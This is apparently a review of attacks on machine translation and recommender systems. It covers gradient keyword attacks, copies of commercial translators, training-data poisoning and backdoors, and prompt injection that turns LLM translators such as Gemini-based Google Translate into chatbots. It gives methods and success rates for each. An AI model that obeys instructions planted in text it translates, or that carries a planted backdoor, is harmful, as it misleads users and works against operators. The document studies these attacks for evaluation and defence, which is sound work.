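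TWGA adjusts a table of scores rather than moving embeddings. The table has one score for each vocabulary word at each position in the source, and the scores initially favor the original words. The attack adds random noise to the scores and converts them to probabilities, which it can blend into the model's input and change smoothly by following the gradient. It penalizes unnatural sentences using two language models, one running left to right and the other right to left. TWGA then picks the most probable word at each unprotected position and tests the resulting sentence. If the sentence fails, the attack draws new noise and tries again, up to 100 times.

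Wu and colleagues tested an LSTM and a transformer, both trained on 31 million English–Chinese sentence pairs. They adapted the earlier attacks so that none of them could change the protected word:

| Attack | Success, LSTM | Success, transformer | Source changed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 10.60% | 32.05% |
| TextFooler with gradients | 45.05% | 32.79% | 7.82% |
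| Targeted Flips | 33.85% | 34.47% | 6.85% |
| Seq2Sick | 57.68% | 47.19% | 14.62% |
| TWGA | 82.82% | 72.91% | 12.15% |

Random replacement now does badly, which suggests that the test filters out most of the easy successes. TWGA still does well, so a translation model can evidently lose a word because of changes elsewhere in the sentence. On a larger set of 53,834 examples from web text, TWGA's success rate against the transformer fell to 57.87%. Those sentences averaged 23 words instead of 36, which left less surrounding text to change, but the paper doesn't establish that this caused the drop.

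These results are weakest on the requirement that altered sentences be meaningful. Wu and colleagues had 100 altered sentences from each attack rated on a three-point scale. For TWGA, raters judged 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. Wu and colleagues emphasize that 94% weren't meaningless, but if only the meaningful ones counted, the 72.91% would shrink to about 25%. This estimate is rough because the raters saw only sentences on which all four attacks had succeeded. The dictionary check can also count a correct translation as an error when the model translates the protected word with a synonym missing from the dictionary.

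### Hiding or replacing a whole sentence

An attacker may want to remove a whole sentence. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) look for a single word to place between two sentences so that the model translates the first and skips the second. They report success in more than half of cases, with altered texts that still score as natural under a language model. This attack largely avoids the problem of validity, because the second sentence is still in the source, word for word, and no ordinary addition in front of it would justify leaving it out. A reader who doesn't know the source language might notice only that the translation seems short.

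An attacker can rarely force an exact sentence with written input, but can with sound. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attacks Seamless and Canary, two systems that translate speech directly. One version of its white-box attack adds faint noise to a recording so that the translation becomes a sentence the attacker chose, such as "Are you insane?" in several languages. For each word of the chosen sentence, the attack gives the model the words before it and adjusts the noise to make that word more likely.

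Liu and colleagues noticed that these systems also translate pure music into specific sentences, so they steered a music generator toward pieces that sound harmless but produce the chosen translation. An attacker can reuse such a piece in any number of videos, while the noise has to be made separately for each recording. They also designed versions to survive being played through a loudspeaker, for instance at a conference with automatic translation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Translators Refuse to Translate*, instead try to stop a speech translation system from translating at all.

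### Do keyword attacks work on newer translators?

The models in the keyword tests were built only to translate, and they were already old or small by the standards of their time. In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues used recurrent networks that read text letter by letter. Seq2Sick's main results, from 2020, are for an LSTM. The 2023 experiments used Marian transformers, and Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper used an LSTM and a transformer trained on data from a 2020 competition.

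No one seems to have published a comparable test on a general language model that translates, so the success rate there is unknown. The formulas would need little change, since a language model also computes a logit for every possible next token, and anyone can compute the gradients of a model whose parameters are public.

Two papers from 2026 study related problems. One, *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026), used gradients to rewrite English texts so that they would be harder to translate. Averaged over three translation models and five languages, translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on xCOMET, a learned score. The gradients came from a separate model that predicts how hard a text is to translate, so the method didn't need access to the translation models. However, it was designed to build harder tests, and it didn't target a keyword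 or have to preserve meaning. In one example, a sentence about a report on Iraq became one about an odd old man who insulted someone at a market.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Cracks*, studied language models that translate idioms with the help of retrieved text. When the retrieved text was wrong, the models' attention shifted from the idiom to that text, and their confidence rose while their accuracy fell. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were even more susceptible and tended to justify the wrong text. This suggests that misleading words near a source sentence can override its meaning, although the researchers weren't trying to force a particular word into the translation.

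## How can a translation service be attacked without access to its inner workings?

Seq2Sick and similar keyword attacks use gradients, which an attacker can calculate only with the model's parameters. Commercial providers keep those secret, and their users see only the translation, without logits or probabilities. An attacker can still use trial and error, as Sadrizadeh and colleagues do with ACT. They tested ACT only on openly available models.

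An attacker can build a surrogate model that imitates the service, use the surrogate's gradients to find sentences that fool it, and submit those sentences to the service. An attacker can also poison the text that the provider trains on, which requires no contact with the service.

### Copying a commercial translator

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song copied the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a transformer on the sentences paired with their German translations. They estimated that collecting this data could cost as little as $10. The table compares the BLEU scores of the services and their copies on news, which the copies had trained on, and on transcribed talks, which they hadn't.

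| Test text | System | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Talks | Service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The result for Nepali to English is more striking, because good training data for that pair is scarce. Google's system scored 22.1, and the best publicly described system scored 15.1. A copy trained on Google's translations of about two million Nepali sentences scored 22.0, so the attacker obtained nearly all the benefit of Google's private data and engineering.

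An attacker benefits more from a copy that makes the same mistakes as the service than from one that translates equally well. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each copy matched the original by calculating BLEU between their outputs. When they copied their own German-to-English models, the copies scored between 63.2 and 69.7. The lowest score came from a copy that used a different type of network and had learned from a different kind of text. Two transformers trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, so even the worst copy was about as close to the original as a second training run would have been. The copies of the commercial English-to-German systems scored between 65.6 and 69.0.

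### Why does a translation reveal more than a label?

An attacker trying to copy a sentiment classifier that returns only "positive" or "negative" learns at most one bit of information per query. A 20-word translation, with each word chosen from a vocabulary of 30,000, could contain up to 20 × log₂ 30,000, or almost 300 bits. The real figure is much lower because many words are predictable from the others, but the attacker still learns far more than from a label.

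A translation model chooses each word much as a classifier chooses a label, so an attacker training a copy of the model can use each word as a separate training example. At 20 words per sentence, 4.5 million translated sentences would provide 90 million examples.

A translator has far more behavior to imitate than a classifier, so it isn't necessarily easier to copy. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work that copied text classifiers. Some classifiers also return probabilities, which show how close a text is to the boundary between two labels, and a translation service normally offers nothing comparable.

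Machine translations can be better training material than human ones. In the trials, a copy trained on the original model's translations learned faster than the original had learned from human translations of the same sentences. Wallace and colleagues think this is because machine translations are simpler.

### How often do attacks on the copy work on the service?

Wallace and colleagues then attacked their copies and tried the successful inputs on the real services. In one attack, they picked a German word in the translation and tried to turn it into its opposite by changing the English sentence. At each step, they used the gradient to choose the 50 most promising replacements for each English word or piece of a word, then tested them on the copy. They didn't let the attack insert an English equivalent of the opposite word. Allowing this would have produced many of the invalid successes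 that inflate the results of other keyword attacks.

Another attack starts with a threat in English and replaces its words while keeping the copy's translation the same. The final input is gibberish to an English reader but still comes out as a threat in German. This could embarrass a provider, though it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

| Attack | Measure | Google | Bing | Systran |
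|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | Success on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Opposite word | Share of successes that worked on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Gibberish | Success on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Gibberish | Share of successes that worked on the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

To see whether the copying had helped, the researchers also attacked an ordinary transformer trained on public data. Those attacks worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks developed on the copy. Copying therefore helps substantially, but translation models share some weaknesses even when neither was trained on the other's output.

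Most attacks failed to transfer, but an attacker can test each sentence on the public service and use only those that work. With a transfer rate of 22%, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%, if the attempts are independent. In one successful case, the researchers changed 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help, and Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C (72°F).

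They also searched for phrases that would disrupt any sentence, by averaging the gradients over many sentences. One phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and all the text after it in 76 of 100 tests. Another changed Systran's translations so much that their BLEU score against its original translations was only 5.46, compared with about 60 when the added text was random. An attacker could reuse such a phrase without running a new search for every message.

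All these attacks worked in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported them to the three companies, so the transfer rates are weak evidence about today's services. The copying method depends less on the details of the 2020 systems because it needs only a large number of translations.

### How a false translation survives the filter

A poisoner has to get false translations past the filter of a parallel data miner, as Xu and colleagues did with the UN refugee agency's news pages. They took a genuine German–English sentence pair containing the phrase they wanted to attack and changed only that phrase in the English sentence, replacing "help refugees" with "stop refugees". In a 25-word sentence, the other 24 words are still a good translation, and the sentence reads naturally. Inserting the false phrase into an unrelated pair would have made both sentences less coherent and easier to reject.

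The researchers mined sentence pairs with Bitextor, the pipeline behind one of the largest public collections of translated sentences, and set a strict quality threshold. Across short, medium and long sentences, Bitextor accepted 35.2% of the false pairs and 42.3% of the same pairs with correct translations. It would therefore probably have rejected most of the failed false pairs even if their translations had been correct. Length affected acceptance more than whether the translation was correct, since Bitextor accepted only 23.6% of correct pairs with 50 or more words.

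### Rare and common phrases

The number of false pairs an attacker needs depends on how many correct translations of the phrase are already in the data. In a collection of about 197,000 pairs with no correct examples of "help refugees", 16 false pairs (0.008% of the data) were enough to produce the false translation in more than 60% of test sentences. In an attack that turned "immigrants" into "illegal immigrants", adding 16 correct examples roughly doubled the number of false pairs needed for a success rate of 80%.

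Xu and colleagues repeated the "immigrants" attack on the design that won a 2019 German-to-English competition. Its training data contained 29.6 million pairs, including 6,356 correct examples of the phrase. The second and third columns are calculated from these totals.

| False pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of the phrase's examples | Attack success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | – | 40.7 |
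| 512 | 0.002% | 7% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 14% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 24% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

With 2,048 false pairs, the attack succeeded in over half of the test sentences, even though correct examples outnumbered false ones by about three to one. This is possibly because the false pairs and the test sentences came from the same collection and so resembled each other. The researchers had also removed 3,512 correct examples from the training data because they overlapped with that collection, so a real attacker might need more false pairs. If Bitextor accepts 35.2% of them, an attacker would have to publish about 11,600 to get 4,096 into the data, although one web page can hold many.

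The attacker needs far fewer false pairs if they enter at a later stage of training. Many developers fine-tune a ready-made model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, more specialized collection. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the competition winner on data containing 32 false pairs, the attack succeeded almost 80% of the time. When they instead poisoned a smaller model and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the average success rate never exceeded 3%, although a model that had seen only a few correct examples sometimes failed to produce the word "immigrants" at all.

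### Poisoning with text in one language

A poisoner can also exploit back-translation. To build a German-to-English system with this method, a developer uses a reverse model to translate English sentences into German, then trains the system on the resulting pairs. People usually wrote the English sentences, so the system learns to produce natural English even if the German is clumsy.

An attacker might publish English sentences that call Albert Einstein "dopey". The attack works only if the reverse model leaves the insult out of the German translation, so that a German sentence without the insult is paired with an English sentence that contains it. If the model translates the insult, the pair is correct, and the system learns to write "dopey" when the German source contains the equivalent word, as it should.

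Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, tried two ways around this. Their injection attack adds the unwanted word to many English sentences, even though most of the resulting pairs will be correct. It can still work because a translation model also learns which English words tend to follow each other. If "dopey" often appears next to "Albert Einstein", the combination becomes more likely regardless of the German source. Placing the word after the name worked better than placing it before, probably because the model generates text from left to right, so the name is already there when it generates the next word.

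The smuggling attack exploits a common fault in translation systems, which sometimes skip words. The attacker runs each poisoned sentence through a reverse model and keeps it only if the German version contains the name but no translation of the insult. Such sentences are rare, so the attacker takes the beginning of a successful one, has a language model write several new endings, and tests the results the same way.

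The researchers first tried this on a small system with about 200,000 translated pairs, 200,000 ordinary English sentences and 1,024 poisoned ones. The second column shows how often the reverse model happened to omit the added word in the injection attack.

| Planted phrase | Word omitted in back-translation | Success of injection | Success of smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
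| "madman Van Gogh" | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat earth" | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

With this much poisoned data, careful selection made little difference except for the phrase "flat earth", whose words were both common in the training data. The advantage of smuggling is clearer when the attacker has less poisoned data or the system has more training data. On the small system, injecting 64 sentences succeeded less than 10% of the time for every phrase.

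On a system trained on five million translated pairs and five million English sentences, 1,024 injected sentences produced "dopey Albert Einstein" only 0.7% of the time. Smuggling was much more effective, with noticeable success from 256 sentences upward. Even with the clean pairs repeated eight times to dilute the poison, 1,024 smuggled sentences succeeded 43% of the time. The paper's claim that poisoning 0.02% of the training set is enough comes from this result. That percentage is a share of the five million English sentences, and the share of all the training data is about 0.01%.

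An attacker doesn't need the provider's own reverse model to select the sentences. Google Translate worked nearly as well, but a weaker reverse model lowered the success rate.

### How does this differ from poisoning a classifier?

If an attacker labels a glowing review "negative" in a classifier's training data, anyone who reads that example can see the mistake. A poisoned translation pair is harder to spot because both sentences can be fluent and all but one or two words correct, so a checker has to know both languages and compare the sentences closely. With back-translated text, the attacker's sentence enters the data without a translation, and the reverse model creates the mismatch later.

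The planted output also looks like ordinary vocabulary. A developer can't simply block the phrase "illegal immigrants", because it is the right translation of some German sentences.

Overall scores are unlikely to reveal that a translator has been poisoned. Suppose a test set has 2,000 sentences of 20 words, and ten contain the attacked phrase. Adding one false word to each changes 10 words out of 40,000, far too few to affect BLEU noticeably. A poisoned classifier that mislabeled ten of 2,000 texts would lose half a percentage point of accuracy, which a developer might also overlook. Poisoning is therefore harder to notice in a translator than in a classifier, but the difference is partly one of degree.

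Testing the translator on the affected topic can make matters worse. When Xu and colleagues measured BLEU on sentences containing "immigrants", the score tended to rise as they added poison, because apart from the planted word the false pairs were good translations of relevant sentences. A developer who saw that result might collect more data from the same source. Of the three network types tested, those that translated better also learned the false translation more readily, with the transformer ranking highest on both measures and the older LSTM lowest.

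Poison may be more likely to survive later fine-tuning in a classifier than in a translator. It did not survive in the translator that Xu and colleagues tested, but they cite a study in which it survived in a text classifier. However, the attackers in the classifier study had access to the model's parameters and the later training data, and adjusted the poison to survive.

### Can poison spread from one language to another?

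Many newer translation systems handle dozens or hundreds of languages with one set of parameters. An attacker could therefore poison the data for a language that few developers can check and hope that it affects a major one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, using a model for English and five languages of South and Southeast Asia. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as the attacked phrases above.

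They put 1,024 poisoned pairs into the Malay–Javanese data and checked whether the planted words appeared in translations from Indonesian to English. Malay and Indonesian share many words, so the model might apply what it learned about a word in one language to the other. The last column shows how much of the poisoned data remained after a language-identification filter removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the data.

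| Type of poison | Success, Malay–Javanese | Success, Indonesian–English | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and false word inserted into random pairs | 17.7% | 13.8% | 76% |
| Correct translation of the trigger replaced | 39.8% | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| False Indonesian–English pairs added to the Malay–Javanese data | 27.4% | 19.9% | 51% |

The success rate of about 20% emphasized in the abstract comes from the method that is easiest to filter. It is also the weakest evidence that poison spreads between languages, because the model trains on false Indonesian–English pairs with the wrong language labels. The other two methods' rates of 13% to 14% are better evidence of transfer. With all three methods, BLEU for Indonesian to English stayed within 0.2 points of the clean model's score.

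Transfer between language pairs depends heavily on shared spelling. When the researchers poisoned Tamil–Javanese data with Tamil trigger words, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time in Tamil-to-English translation but never in English-to-Indonesian, because Tamil has its own script and its words never appear in the other languages' sentences. The experiment covered only six languages, and Malay and Javanese have more training data than many of the languages an attacker might choose.

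Evidence from general language models is mixed on whether poisoning in one language carries over to others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result for OpenAI's GPT-4o in which poisoning examples in one or two languages planted the behavior in more than ten others, usually with success rates above 90%. The paper's own tests on other models replaced 200 of 2,000 fine-tuning examples in English or Chinese and found transfer between languages "largely ineffective". These experiments poisoned the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, so they don't show how often a false translation would spread.

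### Does web-scale training make poisoning easier?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document paired a trigger with random text, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. A hundred documents were not enough. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

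The researchers also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

These findings seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which correct examples helped protect the word "immigrants" from attack. The choice of trigger probably explains the difference. Souly and colleagues chose one that clean text would hardly ever contain, so adding clean data gave the model almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal text. "Immigrants" is a common word, and a corpus ten times as large would contain roughly ten times as many correct translations of it. An attacker would then need more false pairs, though perhaps not ten times as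 many, because when Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and false examples, the attack succeeded more often as both numbers grew.

Web-scale training therefore probably makes it harder to change the translation of a common word. It offers much less protection to a rare name, a new product or a newly prominent politician, because the web may contain few correct examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test translation, so their figure of 250 documents may not apply to false translations. But collecting text from more websites also gives an attacker more places to publish false translations, and developers have a strong incentive to use whatever text they can find for languages with little of it online.

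## What goes wrong when a general language model does the translating?

When a general language model does the translating, an attacker may only need to write a sentence telling the model to do something else. This takes less effort than running a gradient search or poisoning training data.

A model built only for translation learns from pairs of sentences and needs no instruction to translate a new one. If the source text is a request for a poem, the model translates it. A general language model can do many tasks, so the operator has to ask for a translation in the prompt. The model receives the operator's instruction and the user's text as one sequence of tokens and continues it in the way its training makes most likely. In its training data, answers often followed questions and compliance often followed requests, so the model may answer or obey the source text instead of translating it.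 The prompt template can mark where the source text begins, but the marks are also tokens, and an attacker can write similar ones.

The model should translate the whole source, including any instruction that an attacker has added. It can't leave instructions out of the translation, because a recipe or a letter from a tax office consists largely of instructions, and the user wants to read them. Ignoring all instructions wouldn't solve the problem either, because the model has to follow the operator's.

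When a prompt injection succeeds, the model switches tasks and may answer a question, fluently and even correctly, instead of translating it. A classifier with a fixed set of labels can't fail this way, because it always returns one of them. Anyone who knows the source language can see the added instruction, so the altered source isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The error is easier to establish than with a keyword attack, because an answer is never the right translation of a question.

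### Why an answer can score higher than a translation

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested an attack that puts a short instruction before a question, in the same language, telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. They used 817 English questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to check whether language models answer truthfully. They produced German, French, Romanian and Russian versions with a dedicated translation model, which had no tendency to answer questions, and removed the bad translations by hand.

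BLEU turned out to be a poor way of detecting the switch, as one of their examples shows:

| Text | Wording | Reported BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive? | – |
| Answer | No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive. | 39 |
| Good translation | What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness? | 23 |

The answer repeats the last six words of the reference exactly, while the good translation uses different words for "movies" and "being offensive". The gap between their BLEU scores depends on the settings. With the standard formula and punctuation marks counted as words, the good translation scores 44 and the answer 45. These scores are nearly equal, so they still can't be used to find successful attacks.

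Sun and Miceli-Barone replaced BLEU with the share of outputs that end in a question mark, since every reference translation does. A clumsy translation passes this test, but an answer to the question, true or false, normally fails it.

The test can err in both directions. Some of Meta's Llama 2 models copied the English question instead of translating it and did well on the test, despite BLEU scores below 10. Some of Google's T5 models returned only blank space, and the test counted this as a failure even though they hadn't answered anything.

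### Are larger models easier to distract?

The study covered six families of models, ranging from 61 million to 175 billion parameters. Most families did better as they got larger when there was no attack, but under attack the pattern was less regular and sometimes reversed. OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, when attacked while translating from English into German or French, did best at the second or third of four sizes and much worse at the largest. This may be because larger models are better at recognizing and answering requests, which helps the attacker as well as the operator.

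Other results suggest that size isn't the main cause. Larger Llama 2 models also did worse when the prompt contained no example translation, but they did so on ordinary questions too, so the attack can't be the whole explanation. Adding one example translation to the prompt stopped the decline. Two later OpenAI models of the largest size reversed the trend, possibly because their training included computer code or more practice in following instructions. Among the chat versions of Llama 2, the middle-sized model did worst. The T5 models and their instruction-trained versions, FLAN-T5, showed no clear trend.

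### Five ways of injecting an instruction

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems and lets outside researchers add their own tests, called test suites. In 2024, Miceli-Barone and Sun submitted their questions as a test suite for the competing systems in all the language pairs. They included each question in a clean version and five attack formats.

The direct format again places an instruction before the question. The task-switch format starts with a sentence and its finished translation, so the operator's request seems complete, and then asks the model to answer a question. Another version adds an example question and answer. The last two formats repeat these task switches in JSON, a notation programs use to exchange data. If the translation system also stores the user's text in JSON, the model might mistake the attacker's brackets and labels for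 the system's own.

A language model then classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the share classified as answers.

| Format | General language models | Language models tuned for translation | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Direct instruction | 46% | 26% | 14% |
| Task switch | 39% | 31% | 32% |
| Task switch with example | 36% | 27% | 28% |
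| Task switch in JSON | 13% | 10% | 6% |
| Task switch in JSON with example | 22% | 10% | 6% |

The general models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. All three now have more capable successors, so these figures describe the systems of 2024. The prompts for the 2024 models contained four example translations, so adding a single example, which helped Llama 2 in the earlier study, does not solve the problem for all models.

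Miceli-Barone and Sun describe the online services as strikingly robust, which fits the results for the direct format. In the ordinary task switch, however, the services did no better than the tuned models and beat the general models by only seven percentage points, so testing just one format would have been misleading.

The JSON formats produced fewer answers but often caused other failures. With the example included, the judge classed 47% of the general models' outputs as translations and 22% as answers, and the other 31% were neither. An attacker who only wants to stop a text from being translated would count those as successes too.

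Across all the systems, better translators were slightly harder to attack. An extra ten BLEU points on clean questions was associated with a drop of only 1.6 percentage points in the average attack rate, and BLEU accounted for about 14% of the variation between systems. How well a system translates ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle an injected instruction.

### How reliable is the automatic judge?

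The judge was GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4, and its verdicts don't always fit the study's other measures. These are the results for the direct format:

| Measure | General language models | Language models tuned for translation | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be answers | 46% | 26% | 14% |
| No question mark at the end | 38% | 5% | 6% |
| Not in the requested language | 27% | 0% | 0% |

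If the judge was right about the tuned models, at least 21% of their outputs were answers that ended with a question mark. A few outputs may fit that description, for instance if a model answered the question and then repeated it. But the judge also classed 6% of these models' outputs as answers when there was no attack, probably mostly in error, since 98% of all their outputs without an attack ended with a question mark.

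The conflict is worse for the ordinary task switch, where 92% of the online services' outputs ended with a question mark but the judge classed 32% as answers. A correct translation of the attack contains an instruction to answer a question, which may have distracted the judge, since it is also a language model.

Direct instructions disrupted general models much more than tuned ones on all three measures. The exact rates are less certain, and the advantage of online services over tuned models disappears when outputs are scored by the question mark. Neither test measures translation quality, so a system can resist the injection and still translate the question badly.

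### Why English instructions often distract more

In the first study, models were more likely to abandon the translation when the source was in English. The table shows the share of outputs that ended with a question mark, averaged over the models tested.

| Direction | Without attack | With attack | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% | 27.5 |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% | 24.5 |
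| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% | 19.2 |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% | 19.4 |

Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is a stronger distraction in the language a model knows best, which was English for these models. The results show this for the question itself as much as for the injected instruction. Translation from English was much worse even without an attack, and adding the instruction lowered performance by about as much in either direction.

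The averages for German and French aren't a perfectly fair comparison, because the T5 and FLAN-T5 models translated only from English. Those models can't explain the whole difference, though, because the researchers didn't test them on Russian, where a similar gap appeared without the attack (90.3% for Russian to English and 70.8% for English to Russian). Reversing the direction also changes the output language, so some of the gap may come from the models being weaker at writing German, French or Russian.

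The WMT test suite avoided this problem for two language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, by keeping the output language the same and writing the attack in either English or the normal source language. When direct instructions were in English, the judge found 17 percentage points more answers from online services and 16 points more from tuned models, but 23 points fewer from general models. English is therefore not always more effective, and the general models' result is evidence against the explanation based on familiarity.

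### Why training for translation helps

Tuning a language model on translations gives it many examples in which the correct response to a question or request is to translate it. This makes the model more likely to translate than to answer, whatever the source text contains. The protection is incomplete because the model keeps some of its general abilities, and because ordinary translation data rarely includes text made to look like the end of one task and the start of another.

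Developers now want translation models to follow instructions as well. WMT (2026) announces that each text in its main translation task will come with additional instructions, such as to use a formal tone or particular terms, and that failing to follow them will count as a translation error. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports 40% fewer instruction-following errors than the company's previous translation model. A system like this has to obey a request for formal language in the prompt, but translate the same request when it appears in the source text. Better instruction-following could help it distinguish the two, or could make it more likely to obey both. A test of ordinary instructions can't show which happens, because it contains no hostile ones.

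No later test suite seems to have repeated the injection experiment on newer systems. The test suites in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (edited by Haddow, Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) cover subjects such as gender bias, legal language and sports terms. WMT's 2026 call for test suites allows researchers to set a separate prompt for each text, so they could compare different ways of separating the source text from the instruction.

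### Google Translate in early 2026

Google Translate showed the same weakness after Google switched it to a general model. In December 2025, Google began using its Gemini models to translate text in the service, initially in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 other languages (Yao, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, 2025).

In early 2026, a Tumblr user posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions. The user had entered a question in Chinese and, on a new line, an English note asking for an answer in the translation. A LessWrong post, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), describes an attempt to reproduce this on February 7. Google Translate translated the Chinese question into English and added an answer in place of the note. Because the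 output still included the translated question, a test that looked only for that might have missed the injection.

The effect was fragile. With one question, the attack worked about half the time. It also worked with questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French, but failed when the translation was from English into another language, when the note was on the same line as the question, or when the note's wording changed. The model translated notes in French, German and Japanese normally. English notes may have worked because English distracts models, as other evidence suggests, or because English was the output language and the note needed no translation. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

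Some readers of the post reproduced the result and others couldn't. Several reported differences between the desktop and mobile versions. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the behavior occurred only in the new Advanced mode and that switching to Classic mode avoided it. Google had not commented when the article was published. These reports show that the failure happened in a public service, but they come from informal tests over a few days and can't be used to estimate a general success rate.

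The consequences depend on who writes the injected text. A user can try to get material the operator wouldn't want a translator to produce. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* describes screenshots in which someone obtained instructions for making drugs and malware this way.

Injection gives a stranger more power when they wrote only part of the source text, because a stranger who wrote all of it could simply include the false statement they want the reader to see. If a service translates a whole discussion in one prompt, an instruction in one comment might change the translation of everyone else's, much as text planted on a product page might influence how a shopping chatbot evaluates rival products. The LessWrong post raises a similar concern about web pages but didn't test the translation of pages or documents, and the WMT test suite used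 only single lines of text.

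## How far can rewording an item raise it in the recommendations?

A recommender such as Recformer compares embeddings of titles and doesn't follow instructions, so a seller who wants to move an item up the list has to find wording that the model scores higher. Studies since 2024 have found very different effects from such rewording. In one, changing three or four words of a title put the average product on more than five times as many users' lists, but in two others, similar changes did very little.

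### Turning a classifier attack on a recommender

Zhang and colleagues adapted four existing attacks on text classifiers to promote items in recommender systems. DeepWordBug introduces typos, PuncAttack inserts punctuation, and BertAttack and TextFooler replace words, using a language model's suggestions and synonyms respectively. The original attacks select edits that lower the classifier's score for the correct label, while the adapted versions select edits that raise the target item's average result over a random tenth of the users. For Recformer, that result is the item's exposure in the top 50, and for the other three systems it is the predicted probability that a user wants the item.

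The rest of the method is almost the same, but the researchers let TextFooler use slightly less similar substitutes (a minimum cosine similarity of 0.6 instead of 0.7). They also tried two simple methods that need no access to the recommender. One adds words of praise to the end of the title, and the other asks ChatGPT for a more attractive version.

The targets were a random tenth of the products in each of three Amazon datasets. The table shows the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included the average target item, and how similar the new titles were to the old ones.

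| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% | 1 |
| Praise words | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% | 0.88–0.94 |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.79–0.82 |
| PuncAttack | 1.14% | 1.65% | 1.24% | 0.86–0.88 |
| DeepWordBug | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% | 0.70–0.81 |
| BertAttack | 1.37% | 2.71% | 1.38% | 0.85–0.86 |
| TextFooler | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% | 0.71–0.82 |

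On the Sports dataset, TextFooler changed an average of 3.4 words and used 87.5 queries per title. Each query covered about 3,560 users, so a seller would need to see roughly 311,000 recommendation lists to repeat the attack on one title. In a separate test on news headlines, TextFooler raised exposure from 0.72% to 4.56%, so a publisher of false stories might benefit as much as a seller.

Typos multiplied products' exposure by 3.6 to 5.3. Better wording can't easily explain this gain, since a typo gives shoppers no new information about a product. For one toy, swapping two letters in one word raised exposure from 1.1% to 7.0%.

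These results are for a ready-made Recformer that had not been trained on the three datasets. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on each dataset's purchase records, it became harder to manipulate, but TextFooler still raised exposure about fourfold.

### How much of the list would the promoted items fill?

Every user's list has 50 places, so total exposure is fixed. With 18,357 sports products, the average product appears on 50 / 18,357, or 0.27%, of the lists. The target items therefore began with about average exposure.

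About 1,836 items each appeared on 0.28% of lists, so together they filled about 5 of the 50 places on a typical list. At 1.55% each, they would fill about 28. If all the gains held at once, a tenth of the catalog would take up more than half of a typical list, which an operator could easily notice. If each gain held only while the other titles stayed the same, sellers would gain less as more of them used the method.

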